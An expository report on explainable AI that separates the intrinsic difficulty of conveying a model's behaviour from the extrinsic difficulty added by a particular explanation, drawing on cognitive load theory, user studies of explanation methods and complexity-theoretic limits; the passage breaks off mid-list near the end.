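# Intrinsic and extrinsic difficulty in explaining complex models to people

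## What the two difficulties are

Researchers in explainable AI try to make the behaviour of machine-learning models understandable to people. They usually produce an explanation to go with a model's output, such as a chart, a list of rules, a set of similar cases or a passage of text. People often study such an explanation and still misjudge what the model will do. This can happen because the model's behaviour is hard to convey in any form, or because the explanation is poor even though the behaviour is easy to convey.

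A bank might use a model to approve or reject loan applications, with a bar chart beside each decision showing how much each entry on the form influenced it. A loan officer studies the charts for twenty past applications, then predicts the model's decisions on ten new ones and gets four wrong. The model may combine its inputs in a complicated way. For example, a large debt may count heavily against applicants who are new in their jobs but hardly at all against those with long service, except when the loan is for a house. A single bar for "debt" cannot show that pattern. Or the model may simply add up three entries, but the chart lists them among forty bars in alphabetical order and uses the same colour for favourable and unfavourable influences. Either problem could lead to the same number of mistakes, but the remedies differ. A designer can fix the chart in an afternoon. If the model is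 the problem, the bank must replace it, train the officer for longer or accept rougher predictions.

Intrinsic difficulty is how hard a model's behaviour is to convey to a given audience at a given accuracy, even with the best available explanation. Extrinsic difficulty is the further effort and error that come from the form, length or presentation of the particular explanation in use. A little notation makes the relation plain. Let D(M, E) be the time that a given audience needs with explanation E before it can predict model M at the required accuracy. Then:

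- intrinsic difficulty of M = the smallest D(M, E) over all available explanations E
- extrinsic difficulty of E for M = D(M, E) minus that smallest value

If the best available explanation of the loan model takes ten minutes to absorb and the bank's chart takes twenty-five, the intrinsic part is ten minutes and the extrinsic part fifteen. (Time is only one possible unit. A researcher could equally fix the time and count the errors.)

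The definition should include both the audience and the accuracy. A credit analyst who already thinks in ratios of debt to income will need less time than an applicant who has never seen one. *The Role of Individual User Differences in Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) explains such variation with fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological account in which people store a number at several levels of precision. Someone who reads that a classifier has an F1 score of 0.66 (a common measure of how well it classifies) can remember the figure exactly and still not know whether it is good, since that depends on the number of classes and the balance between them. Greater accuracy also takes longer to learn. A person might need a minute to learn a rule such as "two missed payments mean rejection" that matches the loan model on eight applications in ten, but a week to learn to match it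 on ninety-nine in a hundred.

Nobody can try every possible explanation, so the intrinsic difficulty measured with the best available one is only an upper bound. When someone invents a clearer explanation, part of the difficulty that seemed intrinsic turns out to have been extrinsic.

Task difficulty, which is separate from both, is how hard the person's own job is apart from understanding the model. The loan officer may find it hard to judge whether an applicant will repay even when she knows exactly what the model will do. *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI* (2024) compares combinations of simple and complex problems with simple and complex models. A complex model on a simple problem may perform well but be needlessly hard to interpret, while a simple model on a complex problem performs inadequately even if people can easily follow it. Hard problems often need complex models,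 so task difficulty and intrinsic difficulty tend to rise together and are easy to confuse.

### Explanations and simulation

An explanation method is a procedure that produces explanations of a model. The method behind the officer's bar chart is feature attribution, which gives each input feature a score for its influence on a prediction. In a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, the weights supply the scores. For other models, researchers can calculate how sensitive the model is to small changes in each feature, as *What can AI do for me?* (Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes. They can also fit a simple linear model that imitates the complex one around a single case, and read off its weights. A simpler model used in this way to explain a complex one is called a surrogate model.

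A surrogate matches the original model only approximately. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model does. In *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, Pinto and Paquette (2024) treat it as independent of intelligibility, which is how well people can understand the explanation. A loan officer could easily understand a one-line rule that may be wrong for a fifth of the applicants, but would have no use for a printout of every weight in a neural network, even though the printout is perfectly faithful. Errors caused by an unfaithful explanation count as extrinsic here if a better explanation of the same model would remove them. Feng and Boyd-Graber wanted to study only how well explanations communicate, so they used a linear model to answer quiz questions, because the important words and relevant training examples follow directly from how such a model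 works, without approximation.

Simulatability is how well a person can predict a model's outputs, usually after seeing explanations. Forward simulation means predicting the output for a given input. Counterfactual simulation means predicting how a changed input would change the output, or finding a change that would alter it. Pinto and Paquette built a questionnaire with both tasks around a neural network that detects students "gaming" a tutoring program. Participants see a grid showing which of 24 features are present in each of five consecutive student actions, next to the patterns the network has learned to associate with gaming. In the forward task, they decide whether the network would label the actions as gaming and, if so, which pattern they match. In the counterfactual task, they pick the one change that would flip the label from a list of options. Pinto and Paquette concede that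 a participant could match patterns correctly without grasping the model's purpose. Simulatability is therefore narrower than ordinary understanding, though much easier to score.

Pinto and Paquette argue that even a simple model, such as a linear regression or a decision tree, needs something to mediate between its internal state and the user's understanding of it. Somebody still has to choose whether to show a loan officer a three-weight model as a formula, a table or a sentence. The officer cannot interpret a weight of −0.8 beside "utilisation" until she learns that utilisation is the share of a credit limit in use and that a negative weight lowers the chance of approval. A researcher who tests an "interpretable model" on people is therefore testing the model together with one presentation of it, so a poor result does not by itself show that the model is at fault.

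### Cognitive load theory

A brief literature search found no paper that introduced intrinsic and extrinsic difficulty as a pair of terms. The nearest established theory is cognitive load theory, which John Sweller developed in educational psychology in the 1980s to guide the design of teaching materials. *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design* (Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas, 2019) reviews its history.

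The theory starts from two kinds of memory. Working memory holds whatever a person is thinking about at the moment, and can handle only a few new items for a short time. Long-term memory has no such limit, and material that a person has organised there returns to working memory as a single unit, which psychologists call a schema. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) gives the small example of the string CIAFBINSA, which is nine letters to remember, or three items for anyone who knows the American agencies CIA, FBI and NSA. Sweller and colleagues cite a larger example from Adriaan de Groot's work on chess, which found that players' skill could be explained entirely by their memory of positions and the best move for each.

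The load a piece of material imposes depends on its element interactivity, the degree to which its parts make sense only in relation to one another. De Jong (2009), in *Cognitive load theory, educational research, and instructional design*, contrasts vocabulary, where a student can learn each word alone, with grammar or the working of an electrical circuit, where the student has to take the parts together. Intrinsic cognitive load comes from this complexity combined with what the learner already knows. According to Sweller and colleagues, a teacher can change it only by changing what the student must learn or by making the student more expert. Extraneous cognitive load comes from how the teacher presents the material and what the student has to do with it, so better design can reduce it. A standard case is split attention, where a diagram and its labels are in different places and the student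 has to keep one in mind while looking for the other.

Both ideas apply fairly directly to models. Suppose a loan model uses ten yes-or-no features. If it only adds up weights, a person needs ten weights and a cut-off, and can work through the features one by one with a running total. If the features can interact in any way, the person may need to know a separate decision for each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of features. *Mapping data literacy trajectories in K-12 education* (2026) notes that explainability can fall as the number of dimensions grows, because people cannot reason over all the components of a large model at once. Element interactivity suggests that the number of components matters less when people can consider them separately. A chart whose legend is on another page adds extraneous difficulty through split attention.

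### The dispute over separating the loads

Some serious critics of cognitive load theory also question the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic difficulty. On the boundary between the two, de Jong cites an experiment in which DeLeeuw and Mayer tried to raise intrinsic load by making a text's sentences more complex while keeping its content the same. The change seemed to affect extraneous load more. He also doubts that interacting elements account for all intrinsic difficulty, since children find some versions of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle considerably harder than others that need the same number of moves.

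Measurement is a further weakness. Many studies don't measure load but infer it from test results, then use it to explain those same results. Others ask participants to rate their effort or the difficulty on a single scale. De Jong compares two experiments that both used seven-point scales. In one, the best-performing group reported a load of about 3, and in the other, the worst-performing group reported 2.5. Such ratings also don't separate the load caused by the material from the load caused by the presentation.

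Researchers also dispute whether the loads can be added together. The theory's founders held that they can, and they included a third kind, germane load, for the work of learning itself. de Jong objected that germane load is a process while intrinsic load is a property of the material, so adding them makes little sense, and that if both are processes they may interact. Kalyuga (2011), in *Cognitive Load Theory*, argued that germane load is essentially indistinguishable from intrinsic load and may be redundant. By 2019 Sweller and colleagues had themselves stopped counting germane load as a separate part of the total, which leaves two loads and answers part of de Jong's objection. But they now hold that element interactivity determines extraneous load as well as intrinsic load, which makes the two harder to tell apart by measuring the person.

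Even if the loads add together, the errors they cause may not. Suppose, for illustration, that a person can handle seven units of load. A bad chart that adds three units causes no mistakes with a model that adds three, since the total is six. With a model that adds five, the total is eight, and the person starts making mistakes. A researcher therefore cannot measure a chart's extrinsic difficulty on one model and subtract the same amount on another.

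Expertise lowers intrinsic load, because an expert's schemas combine many elements into one. It also lowers extraneous load for people who know the conventions of a certain kind of chart. Intrinsic difficulty therefore can't be a constant of the model. A definition that specifies the audience largely avoids this problem, but researchers must still record who their participants were and what they knew.

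The best reply to the critics is that an experiment can separate the sources of difficulty without separating or measuring each person's cognitive loads. If two groups of similar people study the same model through different explanations, a reliable difference between the groups cannot come from the model. If the form of explanation stays fixed and the model changes, the difference comes from the model or from how well that form suits it. Further comparisons can reduce this ambiguity.

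In *Precision Proactivity*, Lepine, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate the two loads separately. They recorded 34 finance professionals working on a company valuation with GPT-4o, and computed indicators of intrinsic and extraneous load from the transcripts. Across 1,178 observations, each of one participant on one subtask, higher levels of both loads were associated with lower-quality work, with coefficients of about −0.15 for intrinsic load and −0.47 to −0.49 for extraneous load. The gap suggests that the distinction is real, but the evidence is weak because the figures are associations and the researchers describe their indicators as proxies, not direct measurements. They also use intrinsic load to mean the complexity of the valuation, which this report calls task difficulty.

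### Similar terms with other meanings

Two other distinctions in the literature use almost the same words. The more common one is between intrinsic and post-hoc interpretability. *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2018) bases this distinction on when a model becomes interpretable. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes intrinsic interpretability as directly constructing an understandable model, such as a small decision tree. Post-hoc interpretability means creating an additional model to explain an existing one.

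That classifies models by how they were built, but models in the same class can differ widely in intrinsic difficulty. The word "small" in the survey's example matters because size affects how hard a model is to understand. Narayanan and colleagues note that nobody would find a decision tree with 5,000 nodes as interpretable as one with five, yet textbooks list both as interpretable by design. Conversely, a neural network that followed a two-line rule for nearly every applicant would have low intrinsic difficulty at that accuracy, once someone had found the rule. A design label doesn't guarantee faithfulness either. *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (2025) warns that many supposedly interpretable designs later proved to give unfaithful explanations, and cites attention, a mechanism by which neural networks weight parts of their input, as a much-criticised example.

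The remaining pair, intrinsic and extrinsic evaluation tasks, comes from Narayanan and colleagues and describes what an experimenter asks participants to do. An intrinsic task relies on the explanation alone. In verification, for instance, a participant checks whether an input, an output and an explanation are consistent. An extrinsic task also relies on facts about the world, such as when a user judges whether the system is about to make a mistake. A person can fail at an intrinsic task purely because of extrinsic difficulty, for example by losing her place in a badly laid-out list of rules. Extrinsic tasks also add task difficulty, because the participant's knowledge of the domain affects the result.

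## How one test score mixes the two difficulties

Suppose two research groups each publish a test of a new explanation method. In one study, people who saw explanations from method A correctly predicted 88% of a simple model's outputs. In the other, people who saw explanations from method B correctly predicted 66% of a complex model's outputs.

A may have scored higher only because it had the simpler model to explain, and B might have done even better than A on that model, so the scores don't show that A explains better. They also don't show that the complex model is harder to convey, because B's explanations may be badly laid out. Perhaps neither method helped, since people might have scored 88% and 66% after looking at a few examples with no explanation. Choosing between these possibilities takes more measurements, which a later section adds.

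A single score has the same problem. Let S(M, E, P, T) be the share of outputs that person P predicts correctly on test T after studying model M through explanation E. "Users predicted 70% of outputs" is one value of S, and a change in any of the four could change it. Suppose a loan model approves 70% of the applicants in the test. A person who has understood nothing and answers "approve" every time scores 70%. If the tester picks equal numbers of approvals and rejections, the same person scores 50%.

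People's prior knowledge of the task also affects the score. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used a neural network that labels film reviews as positive or negative and is right about 81% of the time. Someone who judged every review correctly would therefore predict 81% of the network's outputs without thinking about the network. Hase and Bansal prevented this by choosing test items on which the network was right only half the time. They also kept the explained examples separate from the test items. One of their methods, LIME, explains each case with a linear surrogate model and displays the predicted probability, so anyone who sees the explanation during the test can read off the answer. Hase and Bansal found three earlier studies that had used the same items for explanation and testing.

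*A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* (Löfström, Hammar and Johansson, 2022) reviewed fifteen surveys and concluded that the quality of an explanation depends on the model, the explanation and the user together. Researchers and readers therefore need further evidence to attribute a score to any one of the three. They still attribute scores without it, and this commonly goes wrong in four ways.

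### The explanation is the model

Some models are simple enough to show to people directly. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, write this case as E(f) = f, where f is the model and E(f) its explanation. Then a researcher who compares a decision tree of depth 3 with one of depth 8 must also increase how much participants read, from at most 8 end points to at most 256. If scores fall, the reason may be that the larger tree behaves in a more complicated way or that people lose their place on a bigger page.

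The description of a model can get longer without any change in the model's decisions. For example, "approve anyone who meets at least three of five conditions" describes a loan model completely. The same model takes ten rules if it is written as separate if-then rules that each list three conditions, and it has twenty end points if it is written as a tree that checks one condition at a time. All three versions make identical decisions, so if people predict better from one than from another, the difference is extrinsic.

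Researchers have often used length to measure difficulty anyway. In *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) found that some papers used the size of the model, such as the depth of a tree or the number of rules, to approximate an explanation's complexity. None of the papers they reviewed reported real experiments on how long people take to understand an explanation. Measured by the number of rules, the ten-rule list above is ten times as complex as the single sentence.

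### Different methods on different models

Few papers on explainable AI test their explanations on people, as the title of *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) states. Comparing two methods therefore often means combining results from separate studies that used different models.

A large experiment by Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, shows how misleading that can be. They recruited 1,150 people to test six feature-attribution methods on image classifiers. Each method produces a heatmap, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the model. Participants studied images together with the model's decisions and the heatmaps, then predicted its decisions on new images without heatmaps. The researchers divided their accuracy by that of people who had trained without heatmaps, so a result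 above 1 means that the heatmaps helped. Two of the six methods, GradCAM and SmoothGrad, did as follows:

| Method | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |

If one paper had tested GradCAM on the huskies and another had tested SmoothGrad on the leaves, GradCAM would have looked better, scoring 1.34 to SmoothGrad's 1.13. With the images swapped, SmoothGrad would have looked better, scoring 1.20 to GradCAM's 1.10. On the leaves alone, the two methods score nearly the same (1.10 for GradCAM and 1.13 for SmoothGrad).

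Measures of explanation quality that are computed without participants are similarly unstable. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites evidence that the ranking of eight attribution methods changes markedly with model type, dataset and evaluation setting. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) lists 18 earlier comparisons, which covered small and varying subsets of methods and metrics. None of them included the method that consistently ranked highest for faithfulness and robustness in the paper's own, broader comparison. Studies with people also produce inconsistent results, which a survey reported in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) attributed mainly to differences in what the studies measure.

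The model can also change within a single study. Hase and Bansal compared five explanation methods. LIME and two others can explain any model, but Prototype is itself a neural network, which classifies a case by the most similar stored example and shows that example as the explanation. So people in the Prototype group were predicting the decisions of a different model than people in the LIME group. The two models were about equally accurate on the film reviews (80.6% and 80.9%), but equally accurate models can make different decisions on many cases. Prototype produced the clearest gain in counterfactual simulation, about 9.5 percentage points. Its explanations may have caused the gain, or a model that works by similarity may be easier to explain.

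### No control condition

Participants in Hase and Bansal's study made their predictions twice, first without explanations and then with them. Before seeing any explanations, they correctly predicted about 63% of outputs for the film reviews and 71% for a table of personal data used to predict income. Hase and Bansal wrote that no earlier simulation study had compared examples with explanations to the same examples without them. Such comparisons have since become common, according to *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024).

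On the income data, LIME raised accuracy by about 11 points, while a composite of several explanations raised it by only 0.3. Without the first round, Hase and Bansal would have seen only that people with the composite explanation predicted roughly seven outputs in ten, which sounds respectable. (With 32 students and margins of error of around ten points, the study cannot rule out a moderate benefit from the composite.)

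In Colin and colleagues' study, people who had trained with GradCAM scored about the same on two models, but GradCAM had helped them much more with one than the other. In the last of three sessions, they correctly predicted 84.1% of the husky model's decisions and 82.4% of the leaf model's. People who had trained without heatmaps scored 62.9% and 78.6%, so GradCAM added about 21 points for the husky model and 4 for the leaf model. The husky model relied on the background, such as snow or grass. People apparently found this hard to guess without a heatmap, which can show it at a glance.

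Subtracting the control score does not fully remove the model's influence, because no explanation can add much to the score when the model is easy. On the leaves, even a perfect explanation could have added only 21.4 points, barely more than GradCAM added on the huskies.

People who see explanations might also score higher just because having something extra to look at makes them pay more attention, not because they learn from the content. A group without explanations can't rule this out, so Colin and colleagues gave another group heatmaps that carried no information about the model. On the leaves, this group scored 80.2% in the last session, only about 2 points below the group that saw GradCAM heatmaps.

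### Ease at the expense of faithfulness

An explanation can also become easier to use because it leaves out part of what the model does. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, distinguishes descriptive from persuasive explanations. A descriptive explanation is the most faithful one possible in a given format, such as a decision tree. A persuasive explanation is less faithful in order to suit its readers, for instance by being shorter or fitting what they already believe. The person who writes it may not intend to deceive anyone. In Herman's example, a researcher fits a tree forty levels deep, then removes everything below the tenth level because the whole tree is too complex for people to understand.

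The line between the two is not always firm, because Herman allows the format to include a size limit, such as "trees of depth less than 10". The most faithful tree within that limit counts as descriptive, though it may omit nearly as much as the tree that the researcher simplified. For evaluation, the amount of faithfulness lost matters more than which label the tree gets. Herman suggests producing the faithful version first and simplifying it in a separate step, which would let researchers measure that loss.

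Subhash and colleagues describe the underlying tension. A model that is simple enough to show whole escapes it, but for any other model, a more detailed explanation is usually both more faithful and harder to follow. (The next section covers proofs of how much accuracy simplification must cost.) LIME makes the trade-off explicit by choosing the explanation with the lowest value of

infidelity + λ × complexity

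LIME returns the explanation with the lowest total of infidelity plus λ times complexity. Infidelity is how much the explanation disagrees with the model near the case being explained, complexity can be the number of features used, and λ is a weight that the researcher sets. Suppose an explanation with three features has an infidelity of 0.20 and one with ten features has 0.08. With λ = 0.01, the totals are 0.23 and 0.18, so LIME returns the explanation with ten features. With λ = 0.03, they are 0.29 and 0.38, so it returns the one with three. Two studies of LIME on the same model can therefore test quite different explanations if they set λ differently.

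A test score can hide what an explanation leaves out. The rule "two missed payments mean rejection" matched the bank's model on eight applications in ten, so a loan officer who applies it perfectly scores about 80%. Her colleague receives an exact list of twelve rules, misapplies it on a fifth of the applications, and also scores 80%. Practice or a clearer layout may reduce his errors but will not reduce hers, because her rule leaves out the information she would need. Her errors may also all fall on one group, such as people applying for home loans. Her problem was also easier, since intrinsic difficulty is lower at a lower accuracy.

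### What ratings miss

A simulation test can detect the loss if enough of its questions cover what the explanation leaves out. Ratings of satisfaction or clarity can't, because raters see only the explanation. The officer with the short rule can't know that home loans work differently, and may reasonably call the rule very clear. Löfström and colleagues define explanation satisfaction as how far users feel they understand, and found it among the four criteria considered necessary in more than half of their surveys.

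The less faithful explanation can even get higher ratings. An accurate heatmap for the husky model highlights the snow, which looks like a mistake, while an inaccurate one that highlighted the animal's face would look sensible. Subhash and colleagues don't count plausibility as a property of explanations, because an implausible explanation may be faithful to a bad model. Herman adds that when users' beliefs are faulty, explanations can score well for agreeing with those beliefs. Researchers then copy the methods that scored well.

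*Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes an experiment with 41 participants. Misleading explanations made people 9.8 times more likely to trust a model, although the model made the same wrong decisions with and without the explanations.

*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) compared people's ratings of explanations with their performance. Online participants practised chess puzzles with a computer assistant that recommended moves. One group received empty explanations, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and another received useful ones, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". In later puzzles without help, the group that had received useful explanations scored higher on average (0.129 against 0.102, on a scale that rewarded speed and few mistakes). But the groups did not differ significantly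 in how satisfied they were or in how much they thought the explanations explained.

This evidence is limited. Only about thirty people per group answered the survey, so it could have missed a moderate difference. The researchers also discarded 163 of the 371 test attempts as incomplete, too slow or too full of mistakes, and the useful explanations did not do significantly better than no explanation. Hase and Bansal got similar results, though, when they asked people to rate on a seven-point scale how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. For the film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 points in the chance of a correct answer. That range includes zero, but as they point out, this doesn't prove that ratings and usefulness are unrelated.

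### When a combined score is enough

Someone choosing a whole system may not need to separate the two difficulties. If a bank can buy only method A with the simple model or method B with the complex one, and mainly wants its officers to anticipate the model's decisions, it can compare the scores of 88% and 66% directly, provided that the tests used similar officers and applications. It could also have officers do their real work with each system, which *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) calls application-grounded evaluation. The result would also include task difficulty, as it should, because the bank's officers will face all of these difficulties together.

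Colin and colleagues defend a combined score for research too. People predict badly when an explanation is either inaccurate or unreadable, so both faults lower the score. They also object to experiments that simplify a method's complicated explanations before showing them to participants, because the method's users get that complexity. This is a good reason to test each method's explanations as they are, but it does not make scores from different models comparable.

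The combined score is no longer enough once someone wants to change or reuse one part of the system. If a bank has bought the complex model with method B and is unhappy with 66%, it cannot tell from the score whether to pay for clearer explanations or a simpler model. Another bank that already has its own model has no reason to expect 88% from using method A with it.

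## Theory of how simply a model can be explained

When people do badly on a test of how well they understand a bank's model, the score may not show whether the model or the explanation is at fault. Theorists have proposed several measures that could be used to calculate the model's share of the difficulty without recruiting anyone: how much computation it takes to answer questions about the model, how short a description of it could be, and how many things a person must keep in mind to follow it.

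### The work of finding an explanation

Many researchers believe that linear models and decision trees are easier to interpret than neural networks. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) looked for a formal property that would support this belief. They treated a model as a function that takes a list of yes-or-no features and returns yes or no, and an explanation as the answer to a question about one input.

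Their definition compares classes of models one question at a time. Computer scientists sort problems into complexity classes by how fast the work needed to solve them grows with the size of the problem. If a question belongs to a lower complexity class for decision trees than for neural networks, decision trees are strictly more interpretable with respect to that question. Such comparisons rest on assumptions like P ≠ NP, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

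One of their questions, "minimum change required", is how few features would have to change to alter the decision. A rejected loan applicant might well ask this.

The fewest changes that would reverse a decision are easy to find for a perceptron, a linear model that outputs yes when its total reaches a cut-off. Suppose a loan model gives +4 for a steady job, +3 for owning a home, +2 for savings, −5 for a missed payment and −2 for a large debt, and approves at a total of 3 or more. An applicant with savings, a missed payment and a large debt gets 2 − 5 − 2 = −5. Clearing the missed payment would add 5, a steady job 4, a home 3 and paying off the debt 2. The computer takes the largest gains first. The first change brings the total to 0 and the second brings it to 4, so the applicant needs two changes. This method finds the smallest number because each feature adds the same amount whatever the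 others are. Even with thousands of features, the computer does little more than sort a list.

A decision diagram is a flow chart of yes-or-no tests that ends in a decision, and a decision tree is a decision diagram whose branches never rejoin. To find the fewest changes that would get an applicant the decision they want, the computer works backwards from the ends of the chart. It gives each end point the value 0 if the applicant wants that decision, and infinity otherwise. Each test then gets either the value of the box that the applicant's own answer leads to or 1 plus the value of the box that the opposite answer leads to, whichever is smaller. For example, if the applicant's answer to "missed payment?" leads to a box with value 2, and the opposite answer leads to a box with value 0, the test gets the value 1. The value at the start of the chart is the minimum number of changes. The method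 needs diagrams in which no route tests a feature twice, since otherwise it could count one change twice or combine contradictory answers.

For neural networks, deciding whether changing at most a given number of features can change the output is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed change quickly by running the network on it, but every known general method of finding one can take a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of features. Barceló and colleagues prove this with a reduction from an old problem about graphs. A small network illustrates the idea. Suppose each feature records whether a road junction has a camera. For every road, one unit outputs 1 if neither end has a camera and 0 otherwise, and the network accepts if these outputs add up to 0. Starting from a town without cameras, the minimum change is the smallest number of cameras that puts one on at least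 one end of every road. Nobody knows a fast general way to find that number. With 50 junctions, there are about ten billion ways to place ten cameras.

Barceló and colleagues obtained these results for four questions:

| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest changes that alter the decision | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Smallest set of features that guarantees the decision | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
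| Whether a given set of features guarantees the decision | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| How many ways of filling in the missing features lead to "yes" | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Polynomial" means the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size, which usually makes it manageable. Computer scientists believe that all the other entries take more than polynomial work, and that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones. As the common view would suggest, neural networks are never easier than the other two. Diagrams are easier for one of the questions and perceptrons for another.

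These complexity classes cannot separate shallow networks from deep ones, because the questions are already hard for networks with a few layers. Barceló and colleagues use a finer scale, which treats the number of permitted changes as a separate and small quantity, to show that networks with 6 layers are strictly more interpretable than networks with 36. This result holds only for the minimum-change question, and it requires limited weight precision and one more unproved assumption.

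All of this concerns the work a computer does to find an explanation. The applicant only reads the result, and "clear the missed payment and find a steady job" takes her the same few seconds whichever model it came from. The definition therefore does not directly measure intrinsic or extrinsic difficulty, but what it measures affects which explanations people get. If the bank's software cannot find the smallest change in reasonable time, it may show a longer list than necessary. A researcher who assumes that list is the best possible explanation will overestimate the model's intrinsic difficulty.

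Barceló and colleagues point out that their notion of interpretability depends on the choice of questions and describes the worst case, so questions about a particular network may be far easier to answer than the table suggests. They do not claim that their notion is the definitive one.

### Redundant paths in decision trees

Even a very simple model can be given a needlessly long explanation. Suppose a bank approves anyone who meets at least one of ten conditions, and writes this rule as a decision tree that checks the conditions in order and stops at the first one met. An applicant who meets only the tenth condition, having a guarantor, asks why the bank approved her. The guarantor is a complete explanation, because having one is enough for approval whatever the other nine answers are. The obvious explanation, her path through the tree, also includes the nine conditions she didn't meet,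 such as having a steady job, a home or savings. With a hundred conditions, the path could include a hundred items when one would still be enough.

*No silver bullet* (2023) develops this point for trees and lists of rules. It defines an abductive explanation as a set of features that guarantees the prediction, but would no longer do so if any feature were removed. A path through a tree can be longer than such an explanation by any number of features. In one example, a tree for tic-tac-toe uses five yes-or-no features, but for one position two of them are enough to guarantee the prediction. The paper concludes that if short explanations are a measure of interpretability, decision trees can hardly count as interpretable.

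It seems better to conclude only that the explanation's nine surplus items are extrinsic difficulty. The model itself requires any one of ten conditions, which is about as simple as a model can be. The surplus items come from using the path through the tree as the explanation, and a better explanation of the same tree removes them. The path is also misleading, because it lists the applicant's lack of a home among the reasons for approving her.

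Software can do the pruning. It leaves out one feature at a time, checks whether the rest still guarantee the decision, and puts the feature back if they don't. Each check on a tree is quick, so the whole procedure is too. It ends with a set from which no feature can be removed, although a smaller set may exist. Finding the smallest is the NP-complete problem in the table above. *No silver bullet* argues that people who inspect a tree usually can't do this pruning themselves.

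The short reason is of limited use, however, because a loan officer who wants to predict the bank's decisions on people without guarantors still has to learn the whole rule.

### The shortest description of a model

Other theorists ask how long an explanation must be, regardless of how long a computer would take to find it. They usually measure length by Kolmogorov complexity, written K(f), which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that gives the same output as a function f for every input. The rule "Approve anyone who meets at least three of five conditions", the ten-rule list and the twenty-end-point tree all make the same decisions, so they have the same K. K therefore doesn't depend on how a function is presented, which makes it a natural candidate for measuring intrinsic difficulty.

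Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language used. Adding a translator lets a program written in one language run in another, so the values for two languages differ by no more than the length of a translator. This difference is negligible for a model that needs billions of bits, but a translator may well be longer than a two-sentence explanation.

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation as a function g that imitates the model f and is simple enough for people, in other words a surrogate model. By Rao's complexity gap theorem, if K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than a fixed constant, then f and g give different outputs for at least one input. The proof is short:

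1. Suppose that g is simpler than f but agrees with it on every input.
2. Then f and g are the same function, so the shortest program for g also computes f.
3. The shortest program for f therefore cannot be longer than the one for g, which contradicts the assumption that g is simpler.

(The argument works without the constant if both lengths refer to the same programming language.)

The theorem guarantees only that the explanation disagrees with the model on at least one input. Suppose an application form has 30 yes-or-no fields, which allow about a billion different applications. The bank's model follows the three-of-five rule, except that it reverses its decision on a thousand randomly chosen applications. Listing the exceptions takes more than 20,000 bits, while a program for the rule alone might take a few hundred. An explanation that gives only the rule therefore omits nearly all of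 the model's description, yet it disagrees with the model on only about one application in a million. Conversely, a model that always reverses the decision of the bank's model has almost the same Kolmogorov complexity but disagrees with it on every application.

Explanation complexity, Rao's term for the length of the shortest program that stays within a given error, is more useful for people who can accept some errors. It is the closest formal counterpart of intrinsic difficulty at a given accuracy. In the example, it drops from over 20,000 bits to a few hundred once the permitted error reaches one in a million.

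Rao also tries to show when simplifying a model must lose a lot of accuracy. The argument considers models whose yes-or-no outputs came from coin tosses. There are far fewer short programs than possible models, so most models have no short program that closely matches them. This counting argument shows that, for nearly all such models, any explanation up to about 18% of the length of the full list of outputs is wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. With 20 features, the list has about a million bits, and the result holds for explanations shorter than about 189,000 bits. Rao claims the same for any explanation even slightly shorter than the full list, which is too strong. An explanation could store 60% of the outputs and give the more common answer for the rest, and it would be wrong on at most 20% of inputs. Unlike these random models, trained models predict well because they have picked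 up regularities, and a short description can use the same regularities.

The number of features also matters, though less directly than one might expect. Rao considers models whose outputs change gradually as their inputs change. One way to describe such a model is to divide each feature's range into intervals and store one output for each combination of intervals. With ten intervals per feature, two features need 100 outputs and ten features need ten billion. These counts are upper limits, because this method can store far more than a model requires. For example, a model that averages its ten inputs also changes gradually, and one line describes it completely. Rao also gives a lower limit for all models of this kind. It cannot be right as stated, because a model that always gives the same output is one of them, and a single number explains it without error.

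Explaining a model only near a single case, as LIME does, can be much simpler, because a model that changes gradually hardly varies within a small neighbourhood. Rao argues that the length an explanation needs grows only slowly as the neighbourhood widens. But Rao's proof does not count the different outputs that an explanation of a wide neighbourhood has to store.

Researchers also cannot infer a model's description length from its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They can describe a network with a million 16-bit parameters in about 16 million bits by listing the parameters and adding a program that runs the network. Like Rao's formulas for linear models, trees and other common types, this gives only an upper limit. If the network has learned to approve anyone who meets three of five conditions, its Kolmogorov complexity is a few hundred bits. Finding a shorter program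 lowers the limit, but no general procedure can establish that a program is the shortest.

### A conflict between four aims

Rao concludes that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret and negligible error. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a related result that also covers systems with random outputs, such as chatbots. They show that these four conditions cannot all hold together:

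- The system works in a complex environment, where correct outputs take many bits to specify even for someone who knows the input.
- The system performs well.
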